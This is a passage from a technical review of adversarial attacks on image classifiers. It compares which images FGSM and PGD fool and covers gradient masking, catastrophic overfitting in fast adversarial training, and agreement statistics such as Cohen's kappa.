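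Mahmood and colleagues traced PGD's failure to rounding. For one image, the classifier gave the correct class a score of 49.2 and the wrong class a score of −48.6. The wrong class's probability was therefore about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which the computer rounded to zero, making the correct class's probability exactly 1. The difference between the predicted probability and the correct one is a factor in the loss gradient, so when that difference is zero, the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to move in. In a separate test, all 1,000 ordinary ballot images had a zero gradient at PGD's first step.

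Rounding does not explain why FGSM worked, since a zero gradient should stop FGSM too, and Mahmood and colleagues do not explain the difference. FGSM's results almost match those of APGD with a margin loss, which avoids the rounding problem. FGSM therefore probably had usable gradients in that experiment, though it is unclear why.

The corrected loss changes how the images should be grouped. At the full budget, FGSM and the repaired iterative attack both fooled the network on every image, so the whole "only FGSM" group moved into "both", even though the images and the network had not changed.

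### Networks that resist only FGSM

The opposite disagreement arises in adversarial training. Making a PGD example for every training image is slow, so researchers often use FGSM instead. This can work well for many epochs (passes through the training data) until catastrophic overfitting sets in and accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, it fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches (the small groups of images used for each training step). Over the same batches, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

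Other experiments that trained with a version of FGSM starting from a random point ended in the same state. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a perturbation budget of 16/255. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) used 8/255 and averaged three runs.

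| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, best checkpoint | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% |
| Zhao and colleagues, after collapse | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| Kim and colleagues, after collapse | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Kim and colleagues, trained with seven-step PGD | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% |

Kim and colleagues' collapsed network was more accurate on images perturbed by FGSM than on unaltered ones, so FGSM was correcting some of the network's mistakes. When they applied FGSM only to images the network already classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%, almost the same as without an attack.

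Short PGD runs can also miss the collapse. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. After a collapse, FGSM and a short PGD run can therefore both fail on an image where a longer run would fool the network.

#### Smaller steps in the same direction

FGSM training uses only the end of the full step, not the points in between. This does little harm when the loss surface is nearly linear, because a network that is correct at both ends of the step is likely to be correct throughout. When the surface is curved, training can raise the margin at the end of the step but leave a region of misclassified images closer to the original image.

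Kim and colleagues found such regions. For each image, they tested 100 points along FGSM's step. Among the images that the network classified correctly both before the attack and after the full step, they measured the share it misclassified somewhere in between, which they call distortion. In one run, distortion first rose in the 22nd epoch, just as accuracy under PGD fell. When the distortion disappeared between the 45th and 72nd epochs, the network became robust again. After that, it lost its robustness for good, and the distortion stayed high. Networks trained with two multi-step methods had no distortion at any stage.

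Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured a network's accuracy at different lengths of the FGSM step. Before a collapse in the 13th epoch, longer steps fooled the network more often. Afterwards, its accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step and rose as the step grew longer. At a training budget of 8/255, an FGSM attack with a budget of 1.6/255 would therefore fool more images than one with the full 8/255.

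A shorter step in FGSM's direction can fool the classifier even when the full step does not. PGD can exploit this vulnerable region because it stops at intermediate points.

### Competing explanations

Kim and colleagues blame the fixed length of FGSM's step, not its direction. One of their experiments suggests that each image needs its own step length. Choosing the length separately for each image prevented the collapse, but shortening the step for all images to the same average length did not.

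Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results make it doubtful that this is the whole cause. They tracked the collapse batch by batch and found that accuracy under PGD fell to zero before short FGSM steps became especially harmful. In between, FGSM was ineffective at every step length they tested. They also trained a network with a one-step attack that adjusts its step length to each image. That network collapsed too, but longer steps remained more harmful than shorter ones. The training attack failed because its changes to the images became too small.

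Pan's measurements also suggest that the training attack's direction diverges from PGD's before the model loses robustness. The cosine between the two directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only afterward. This agrees with the fall in gradient alignment that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed. The misclassified region along FGSM's step may therefore be a later stage of the collapse in some runs, rather than its trigger.

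Some training images seem more likely than others to make a model collapse. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) grouped CIFAR-10 images by the size of their gradients and trained a separate model on each group. As the attack's step size increased, the models trained on images with large gradients collapsed first.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern to training images so that the network learns to respond to it. They propose that FGSM's changes come to contain a weak pattern for each class, and that the network uses this pattern to recover the correct label. This would explain why FGSM can raise accuracy above its level on unaltered images. However, their plots show the changes for different classes overlapping completely after the collapse, so any such pattern must be a small part of the change. They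 support the idea by showing that a training term based on the distance between each change and the average change for its class prevented the collapse in one method.

Pan instead asks why training does not undo the damage. He compared the collapsed network with a running average of its recent weights, which was still robust, and tested networks on the line between the two. Along the whole line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD lost 69–77% of its value. Because the loss hardly changes, training does little to move the weights back. This explanation is compatible with either a bad direction or a bad step length, because in both cases FGSM stops producing images that the network misclassifies.

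### How well the remedies work

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to check a few points along FGSM's step and train on the first one that fools the network. With three checks, training took 3.9 hours and accuracy under PGD was 33.9%, compared with 11.1 hours and 40.5% for seven-step PGD training. Other methods are meant to keep the loss surface straight. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, rewards steady gradients, and *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also reports a flatter surface without the misclassified region. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli made a simpler change to FGSM with a random start by letting the altered image go outside the budget during training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest budget at which training stayed stable rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

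Zhao and colleagues found that further training on unaltered images repaired a collapsed network only briefly, so they also propose penalizing weights that lie far from their layer's average.

Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on a set of held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. He compared it with the published results of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a common test of fast training methods. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at a budget of 8/255:

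| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| Checking points along the step (Kim and colleagues) | 38.33% | 18.83% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Resetting to average weights (Pan) | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Each result comes from the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images, so the plain FGSM result reflects its performance before any collapse. By this measure, checking points along the step adds little. The last two rows are close, but the reset explains only part of Pan's result. His underlying training method is strong on its own, and the reset was never triggered on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, half the runs collapsed without the reset, and none of the four runs with it did. Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails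 with plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights lose their robustness too.

### The same images under different training

Kim and colleagues tested two networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 test images. FGSM fooled the collapsed network on only about 0.1% of the images, so the share on which both attacks succeeded could be no larger. FGSM fooled the PGD-trained network on about 33% of the images, and PGD probably succeeded on most of those too. The overlap for the PGD-trained network is an estimate because they did not publish results for each image.

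A change in the training data had a similar effect on the ballot classifiers. Mahmood and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 on the same ballot images plus a large number of artificial, ambiguous marks, then attacked it with images from the same source as before. At the full budget, PGD now succeeded on 83.4% of the images and FGSM on 52.0%, so both succeeded on at least 35.4%. On the first classifier, there was no image on which both attacks succeeded. PGD's success rate on the second classifier was the same at budgets of 4/255 and 255/255, which is another sign of gradient masking. Some of the remaining disagreement therefore probably also comes from a failed search.

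Vulnerability still depends partly on the image. In Pan's experiment, images with the smallest score margins tended to lose robustness first during the collapse. A second training run produced a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pan also compared which images survived AutoAttack across networks trained in different ways. The average rank correlation was 0.82 among networks that had not collapsed, but 0.386 for collapsed networks. He did not make this comparison for FGSM, so it does not measure how much the sets of images fooled by the two attacks overlap. It does suggest that one network's vulnerable images are a good guide to another's only when neither network has collapsed.

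## How far the two fooled sets overlap

Even when a researcher has recorded both attacks' outcomes for every image, the number of images on which both succeed can be misleading, because two attacks that each succeed on many images will overlap on many of them by chance.

### Allowing for chance

Suppose that a network classifies 1,000 images correctly. At some budget FGSM fools 600 of them, PGD fools 950, and both fool 590.

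| Large budget | PGD succeeds | PGD fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds | 590 | 10 | 600 |
| FGSM fails | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The two fooled sets overlap only slightly more than chance would predict. PGD fooled the classifier on 590 of the 600 images where FGSM did (98%), but it succeeded on 95% of all the images. At that rate, it would succeed on about 570 of 600 images picked at random, 20 fewer than the actual overlap.

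Now suppose that at a smaller budget FGSM fools 300 images, PGD fools 400, and both fool 290.

| Small budget | PGD succeeds | PGD fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM succeeds | 290 | 10 | 300 |
| FGSM fails | 110 | 590 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

PGD succeeded on 97% of the images that FGSM succeeded on, slightly less than in the first example. But only 120 images would be shared by chance, so the overlap is much further above chance than it was there.

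Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences, puts this comparison into one number. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to test whether neural networks and people misclassify the same pictures, and they call the result error consistency. For two attacks with success rates $p$ and $q$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}, \qquad C = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $A$ is the share of images on which both attacks succeed or both fail, and $C$ is the share expected if the outcomes were independent. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. In the first example, $A$ is 0.63 and $C$ is 0.59, so kappa is about 0.10. In the second, $A$ is 0.88 and $C$ is 0.54, so kappa is about 0.74.

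The two attacks' outcomes are clearly related, even though kappa is only 0.10. FGSM succeeded on 62% of the images where PGD succeeded, but on only 20% of the 50 where PGD failed. If the outcomes were independent, the number of images fooled by both attacks would usually be within about 7 of 570, so the observed 590 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kappa is low mainly because the attacks' success rates are so different. Even if PGD had succeeded on all 600 images where FGSM did, kappa would have been only 0.15. In the second example, the highest possible kappa is 0.78.

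Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn about this ceiling. They also prove that kappa is zero if one party is always right and the other is not. Likewise, kappa is zero when PGD fools every image and FGSM misses some, no matter which ones it misses. When both fool every image, kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

### Budgets and models that make the question informative

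Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test conditions in which the reference party is right half the time. For attacks, that means a budget at which PGD fools about half the images. Chance agreement is then 50% whatever FGSM's success rate, and kappa becomes $1 - 2d$, where $d$ is the share of images on which the attacks disagree. If one party copies the other's answers on some share of the trials and answers independently on the rest, as Klein and colleagues imagine, kappa under these conditions equals the copied share. Kappa still has a ceiling when the attacks' success rates differ. If PGD fools 50% of the images and FGSM 30%, they must disagree on at least 20%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.6.

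The precision of kappa also depends on the number of images. When Klein and colleagues simulated a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and wider when success rates were close to 0% or 100%. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would give a much narrower interval. A researcher can estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing images at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa for each sample.

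On ordinarily trained networks, the usual budgets are too large for a useful comparison of the two fooled sets. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) tested an Inception v3 network at budgets from 1 to 40 on the 0–255 scale. Iterative attacks soon reached 100% success, while FGSM's success rate fell at the larger budgets. Once an iterative attack fools every image, the images fooled by both attacks are those fooled by FGSM. Durgule recorded the step at which PGD first fooled each Fashion-MNIST image at a budget of 0.1. On the ordinarily trained network, PGD fooled most images at the first step. On a network adversarially trained at that budget, it fooled some early, while others were still classified correctly after many steps. On one trained at 0.2, many were still classified correctly after all 20 steps. Only the adversarially trained networks leave much room for images to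 differ in how easily they are fooled.

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images comes close to the recommended conditions. If the images it already got wrong stayed wrong, its accuracy figures at a budget of 8/255 imply that FGSM fooled about 36% of the correctly classified images and seven-step PGD about 43%. Those rates alone are compatible with any kappa from −0.64 to 0.85, and kappa would be highest if PGD fooled every image that FGSM did. On the ordinary network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked at 4/255, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.2%, so kappa must be close to zero even if PGD fooled every image that FGSM did.

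The ceiling on kappa also depends on the stage of training. *Batch-in-Batch* (2024) tracked the success rates of ten-step PGD and N-FGSM, which is FGSM started from a noisy image, while CIFAR-10 networks trained. Under two standard kinds of adversarial training, PGD's success rate became much higher than N-FGSM's over time. Two checkpoints of the same network can therefore have different kappas simply because the gap between the success rates has grown.

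Some researchers already choose budgets to suit the network. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) sets each model's budget so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (2019) uses four budgets per dataset, which roughly match the smallest perturbations that would fool 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the images. FGSM's success rate in the second paper was significantly lower than the other attacks', so the ceiling on kappa would be a problem even at well-chosen budgets. Both papers report success rates but not the joint outcomes needed to calculate kappa.

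### How similarly the attacks rank images

Raina and Gales avoid choosing a single budget. They estimate each image's minimum perturbation with several attacks, then use the Spearman rank correlation to compare the image rankings from two attacks.

They used the 10,000 images that they had held out from the training data of CIFAR-10, and another 10,000 from CIFAR-100. The networks were a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, three common designs, and PGD took eight steps. They also compared FGSM with four other attacks. Two of them, C&W and the basic iterative method (BIM), are familiar from earlier. L-BFGS takes its name from the optimization routine that it uses to search for a small successful change, and JSMA tries to change only a few influential pixels. On CIFAR-10, FGSM's order correlated with the others' as follows:

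| Attack compared with FGSM | VGG | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.951 |
| BIM | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.950 |
| C&W | 0.869 | 0.820 | 0.945 |
| L-BFGS | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.938 |
| JSMA | 0.838 | 0.852 | 0.901 |

On CIFAR-100, the correlations with PGD were 0.947, 0.900 and 0.911. The correlations with BIM, C&W and L-BFGS ranged from 0.907 to 0.946. Those with JSMA were 0.899 on ResNeXt and 0.912 on DenseNet.

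High correlations with PGD and BIM are unsurprising, since both repeat FGSM's step. The results for C&W, L-BFGS and JSMA are more informative because these attacks search differently and usually keep a different measure of the change to the image small. Images that need a large budget under FGSM tend to need a large change under all of them.

However, a rank correlation ignores perturbation size, which matters when both attacks have the same budget. Raina and Gales call an image attackable if its smallest successful perturbation is below one threshold and robust if it is above a second, higher one. They set these thresholds at 0.05 and 0.39 for FGSM, but lowered them to 0.03 and 0.10 for PGD because it succeeds with much smaller changes. Even if the images had the same order under both attacks, one attack could still fool a large group of images that the other does not at a budget of 0.05.

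#### Predicting PGD's results from FGSM's

Raina and Gales also tested whether vulnerability to FGSM could predict vulnerability to PGD. For each of the three networks, they trained a small detector to predict, from the network's internal representation of an image, whether FGSM's smallest successful perturbation was below the threshold. They trained other detectors to recognize robust images. They then combined the detectors' predictions and tested them on new images with a fourth network (a Wide ResNet), using PGD's perturbation sizes instead of FGSM's.

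For comparison, they used confidence, the probability a network gives to its chosen class, on the theory that low-confidence images are easier to attack. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that belonged to the group with the share of the group that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1. "Attackable" and "robust" here mean attackable or robust on all four networks.

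| Group to find, under PGD | Confidence of the fourth network | Confidence of the other three | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| Attackable, CIFAR-100 | 0.846 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Robust, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Robust, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

F1 scores are hard to judge without knowing how common the group is, because flagging every image scores well when most images belong to it. Raina and Gales gave each method the cut-off that produced its best F1 score, and every method had a cut-off that flagged every image. Flagging every image therefore can't have scored higher than the lowest figure in each row. The detector beat that figure by 0.14 on CIFAR-10's attackable images and by 0.05 on CIFAR-100's, so FGSM's results carried information about PGD's.

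The detector's lead over the confidence of the other three networks was only about 0.02 in both cases, and measuring confidence requires no attack. The detector's clearest advantage was in finding robust images on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than the other networks' confidence, scoring 0.146 against 0.291, when the task was to find images robust on the fourth network regardless of whether they were robust on the others.

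### Why some agreement is expected

FGSM and PGD both overestimate the size of the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier. If that minimum size varies a lot between images, the two estimates will be correlated even if the attacks have little else in common.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured the overestimates. They used an exact solver to find the true minimum for about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those where it could not confirm the answer. They tested nine small networks per dataset, with three designs and three kinds of training for each design. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 weights. For every image, they also searched for the smallest budget at which each attack worked. The table shows the average excess over the true minimum and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true minimum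 that a straight-line fit to the attack's sizes explains.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 excess | CIFAR-10 $R^2$ | MNIST excess | MNIST $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32% | 0.85 | 44% | 0.76 |
| PGD | 19% | 0.95 | 11% | 0.98 |
| Random noise | 1,207% | 0.91 | 414% | 0.62 |

Random noise uses no gradient, and on CIFAR-10 it needs changes about 13 times larger than the true minimum needed to fool the classifier. Yet the sizes of its changes correlate with that minimum at least as strongly as FGSM's do. A high correlation between two attacks is therefore weak evidence that they exploit the same weakness in an image.

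If FGSM and PGD shared only the true minimum and their errors were independent, their expected correlation would be the product of the square roots of these $R^2$ values, about 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on MNIST. Raina and Gales found 0.84 to 0.95, though the comparison is rough because they used much larger networks and correlated ranks instead of sizes. Still, two noisy measurements of the same distance could produce correlations about as high as theirs.

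A small experiment in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) fits this explanation. The method estimates the share of altered images within a given distance that a network misclassifies, and uses this to judge how hard each image is to certify as robust. This hardness measure does not use PGD or C&W, but its correlation with the smallest successful perturbation averaged 0.86 for PGD and 0.84 for C&W. The individual correlations are imprecise because the experiment used only 25 images per model.

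Marro and Lombardi's results also suggest that FGSM seldom succeeds where all stronger attacks fail. Marro and Lombardi took the smallest change found by any of seven methods. Removing FGSM from the group left the average excess the same to two decimal places on both datasets, so FGSM almost never found a noticeably smaller change than the best of the others. If PGD alone did as well as the group, FGSM's fooled set would lie almost entirely inside PGD's, and the kappa for the network of Mądry and colleagues would be near its ceiling of 0.85. This extrapolates from small networks to a large one and assumes that masked gradients are not weakening PGD.

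### Images near the threshold

A correlation over all images mostly reflects the easy comparisons between images that the classifier gets wrong under almost any attack and images that need a very large change before it gets them wrong. The disagreements between FGSM and PGD come from the images in between.

Suppose the perturbation sizes that the two attacks need to fool the classifier follow a joint normal distribution, and each attack has its own budget, set so that it succeeds on exactly half the images. A rank correlation of 0.84 would mean that the attacks have the same outcome on 82% of the images, with a kappa of 0.65. A correlation of 0.95, the highest in Raina and Gales's results, would give 90% and 0.81, so the attacks would still disagree on one image in ten. If both attacks had the same budget, FGSM would succeed on fewer than half the images and the agreement would be lower.

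The two orders could differ greatly among images close to the threshold. In the same model, the correlation between the two attacks' sizes within the middle fifth of images in the PGD order falls to about 0.2 if the overall rank correlation is 0.84, and to about 0.4 if it is 0.95. Real sizes may not follow a normal distribution, but restricting the range usually weakens a correlation.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives direct evidence that PGD's failures are concentrated among images that need nearly the whole perturbation budget. It used an exact solver to find the true minimum adversarial perturbation for MNIST test images. It then ran PGD from a single random start on the images that had an adversarial example within the budget, grouping them so that the minimum perturbations in each group differed by no more than 0.01. On four networks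 with the same design, PGD's success rate dropped sharply as the minimum approached the budget.

FGSM probably fails over a wider range of true minimums below the budget than PGD does, since its perturbation sizes exceed the true minimum by more. With the average excess that Marro and Lombardi measured on CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 would let FGSM fool images whose true minimum is up to about 6.1/255 and PGD those up to about 6.7/255. Only PGD would fool images between these values, and neither attack would fool those between 6.7/255 and 8/255. The excess varies from image to image, so the real limits are not sharp. But the overlap at any budget must depend heavily on how many images have a true minimum just below it. If a network has many such images, the two attacks could disagree often even when their rank correlation is high.

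### Forty attacks on the same 500 images

Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning*, counted how many attacks worked on each image. They applied 17 attacks to 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 50 from each class. Several attacks had versions that measure the size of the change to an image differently, for a total of 40 variants. They made adversarial examples on three small networks, LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11, and tested each example on all three.

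Most images were sensitive to about 10 of the 40 variants. For 23 images, every variant produced an example that all three networks misclassified, whichever network it was made on. Idika and Akturk conclude that some images are inherently sensitive to attack and others insensitive. They list examples of each, but image 481 appears in both lists.

The 23 images may have little to do with attacks, since all three networks could have misclassified them from the start. The networks' test accuracies were 66.6%, 76.0% and 85.9%, so they should misclassify about 167, 120 and 71 of the 500 images before any attack. Idika and Akturk describe no step that removes such images. All three networks would be wrong on about 6 images if their errors were independent, and on about 71 if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The 23 images fall well within that range, and Geirhos and colleagues found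 that networks of different designs tend to make the same mistakes.

The budget is a further difficulty. Idika and Akturk set it at 1.0 for every measure of size, but this number means very different things for each:

| Measure of the change | What a budget of 1.0 allows on a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value (L-infinity) | Replacing the whole picture with any other |
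| Straight-line distance (L2) | About 4.6/255 per pixel value, if spread evenly |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | About 0.08/255 per pixel value, or one value moved from dark to bright |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as Idika and Akturk's data preparation implies, FGSM's full step at an L-infinity budget of 1.0 would make nearly every pixel value completely dark or completely bright. Misclassifying the result would not indicate a weakness in the original image. Idika and Akturk found that the L-infinity versions of the attacks distorted images far more than the other versions did.

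The unequal budgets probably also explain why most images were sensitive to about 10 variants. Of the 11 variants that Idika and Akturk identify as especially powerful, 10 used the L-infinity measure, and the other rotated and shifted the picture. An image that resisted every realistic attack could still be fooled by those 10 because their budget was practically unlimited. The L-infinity versions of FGSM, PGD and BIM caused the most errors, so FGSM and PGD probably both succeeded on most of the images, but at this budget their joint success gives no information about shared vulnerability.

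Even with a smaller budget, the counts would not measure how far the two fooled sets overlap, because they mix white-box success with transfer and do not show which variants worked on which image. Two images that are each sensitive to 10 variants might have none of them in common.

### Other comparisons image by image

There appears to be no published two-by-two table of FGSM and PGD outcomes for the same images. The closest equivalent is Liu and colleagues' comparison of PGD and C&W, whose percentages give a kappa of about 0.93. If their successes include images that the network misclassified before the attack, the true kappa is slightly lower, and would be 0.92 if such images made up 16% of the dataset. FGSM's success rate usually differs from PGD's more than C&W's does, so the kappa for FGSM and PGD would probably be lower.

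Strong attacks also miss different images. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 110 variants of PGD, all with an L-infinity budget of 0.024, or about 6/255. The variants combined 22 loss functions with five sources of gradients (the network itself and four others). The best single variant reduced accuracy to 60.9%, but only 56.5% of the images were classified correctly under all 110, so at least 4.4% survived the best variant and fell to another. On four networks with modified forms of adversarial training, the difference was between 4.9 and 5.7 percentage points.

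Most of this difference came from the choice of loss. With the standard loss alone, combining all five gradient sources lowered accuracy only from 62.3% to 61.9%. Many of the other losses target a single wrong class, so an attack using one of them can fail on an image that is close to a different class. Xia and colleagues did not test FGSM, but their results show that two attacks can differ on several percent of images even when both use many steps and the same budget.

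*Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020) presents a set of images that were harder to perturb on every model tested. It reports results for FGSM, PGD and DDN, an iterative attack that looks for a small L2 change. These results support the idea that some images resist several attacks at once, but they are for the set as a whole, not for each image.

More recent comparisons of attacks also combine results across images. *AttackBench* (2024) tests many gradient attacks under the same conditions and gives each an overall score for how close it comes to the best known results.

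Researchers could build the missing table for small networks from existing data. Marro and Lombardi released the adversarial examples from their experiments, along with the exact solver's answers, as a dataset called UG100. For any budget, the sizes of the FGSM and PGD perturbations would show which images each attack can fool, and the solver's exact minimum would show which of the remaining images no attack can fool.

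## What the vulnerable images have in common

FGSM and PGD search in different ways, but images that are harder to attack with one tend to be harder to attack with the other. The simplest explanation is that some images lie close to a decision boundary, where almost any competent attack will find an error. People often add that the boundary near such an image is almost flat and that many different changes to the image cross it. These claims need separate evidence, because an image can lie close to a boundary that bends sharply or that only a few of the allowed changes cross.

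### Spare budget

A successful attack shows that an image's distance from the decision boundary is at most the size of the perturbation, and *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses FGSM to get this upper limit. The claim that vulnerable images lie close to a boundary is therefore informative only if it includes how far inside the attack budget the boundary lies, or if a measurement made without an attack predicts that distance.

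Distance matters because spare budget can make up for a poor choice of direction. Suppose the margin falls at a steady rate $w_i$ for each pixel, but the attack moves some pixels the wrong way. If a share $q$ of its signs is right, and the wrong ones fall on pixels of average importance, the margin falls by $(2q-1)\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The minimum perturbation is $r = m/\|w\|_1$, so the attack succeeds when

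$$q > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

| Minimum perturbation as a share of the budget | Share of signs that must be right |
|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 95% |

If the decision boundary lies at a quarter of the perturbation budget, an attack can move more than a third of the pixels in the wrong direction and still succeed. If the boundary lies at 90% of the budget, the attack can move at most one pixel in twenty in the wrong direction.

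On a curved surface, FGSM will get some signs wrong that PGD can correct later. The formula therefore suggests that "only PGD" images will cluster near the limit, and the overestimates that Marro and Lombardi measured suggest the same. The PGD runs by Doldo and colleagues imply that at least half of the images that fooled the classifier had a minimum perturbation of no more than three quarters of the budget. On those images, FGSM could get about one sign in eight wrong and still succeed. This prediction comes from a simple model, and the real share of wrong signs on each image is unknown.

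### Fragile photographs in ImageNet

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) tested whether some source images are easier to attack than others. It used the 19,025 images in the ImageNet validation set, about 38%, that seven networks all classified correctly. Five of the networks were convolutional (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), and two were vision transformers (ViT-B and ViT-L), which process an image as a sequence of patches.

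The researchers attacked every image on every network with PGD, C&W and MI-FGSM. Unlike FGSM, MI-FGSM is iterative, and it uses a running total of past gradients to choose the direction of each step. Both PGD and MI-FGSM took 50 steps within a perturbation budget of 38/255. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, but the researchers counted a transfer whenever one of the other six networks assigned the image to any wrong class. Seven networks give 42 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, so each image has a transfer count from 0 to 42 for each attack.

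The researchers did not test single-step FGSM, and they left out white-box success, which they considered trivial to achieve. The results therefore can't show which images are vulnerable to both FGSM and PGD, but they do show whether the same images are vulnerable to several attacks and across several models.

Adversarial examples transferred in about 22% of possible cases with PGD, 14% with C&W and 67% with MI-FGSM. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times out of 42, and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. Images that transferred more often also tended to need smaller changes.

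Ozbulak and colleagues then tried two kinds of random noise and a uniform shift, which adds the same amount to every pixel value. These changes use no gradient and stayed within the same 38/255 limit. At least one of the seven networks changed its prediction for 9,615 images, just over half. PGD examples made from these "fragile" images transferred far more often than those made from the other 9,410. The label is loose, because an image counts as fragile even if only a single weak network changed its prediction.

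These source images differ from the altered images that attacks produce, which are unstable for a different reason. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a small mask across CIFAR-10 images and found that a network's confidence fluctuated more on images altered by nine attacks, including FGSM and PGD, than on the originals. An altered image often sits just past a decision boundary, so its instability is weak evidence of how easy the original was to alter.

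#### What the networks' probabilities predict

For each source image, Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest class probability by the highest. A ratio close to 1 means the network nearly classified the image differently. The table shows how often PGD examples transferred for the images with the highest and lowest ratios.

| Surrogate and target | Lowest tenth by ratio | All images | Highest tenth by ratio |
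|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% |
| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |

The difference was smaller for MI-FGSM, which transferred well from almost any image. Its transfer rate from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 was 53.2% in the lowest tenth and 81.7% in the highest.

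Across all images, the correlation between the ratio and the transfer count was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for C&W and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. A straight-line fit therefore explains only 18% to 34% of the variation in the transfer count (the square of the correlation).

This is partly because the ratio measures the score margin, not the distance to the boundary. For an image that the model classifies correctly, the standard formula for class probabilities makes the ratio equal to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the score margin. On a nearly linear surface, the distance is about $m/\|g\|_1$, so it also depends on the gradient. An image with a margin of 2 and a gradient sum of 50 is about 10/255 from the boundary. One with a margin of 4 and a gradient sum of 200 is only about 5/255 away, although the model is more confident about it. Raina and Gales found that confidence predicted vulnerability almost as well as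 their trained detector did, which suggests that the gradient's contribution is often modest.

The ratio also shrinks the differences between confident images. Margins of 5 and 10 give ratios of 0.0067 and 0.00005, which are practically the same in a straight-line fit. The study also started by discarding every image that any of the seven networks misclassified, which removed many of the images closest to a boundary. Both effects probably weaken the correlations, so the true link between distance and transfer could be stronger than 0.58.

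An image with a low transfer count can still lie close to the boundary of the model under attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that many PGD examples do not transfer at all at small budgets.

#### Differences between random samples

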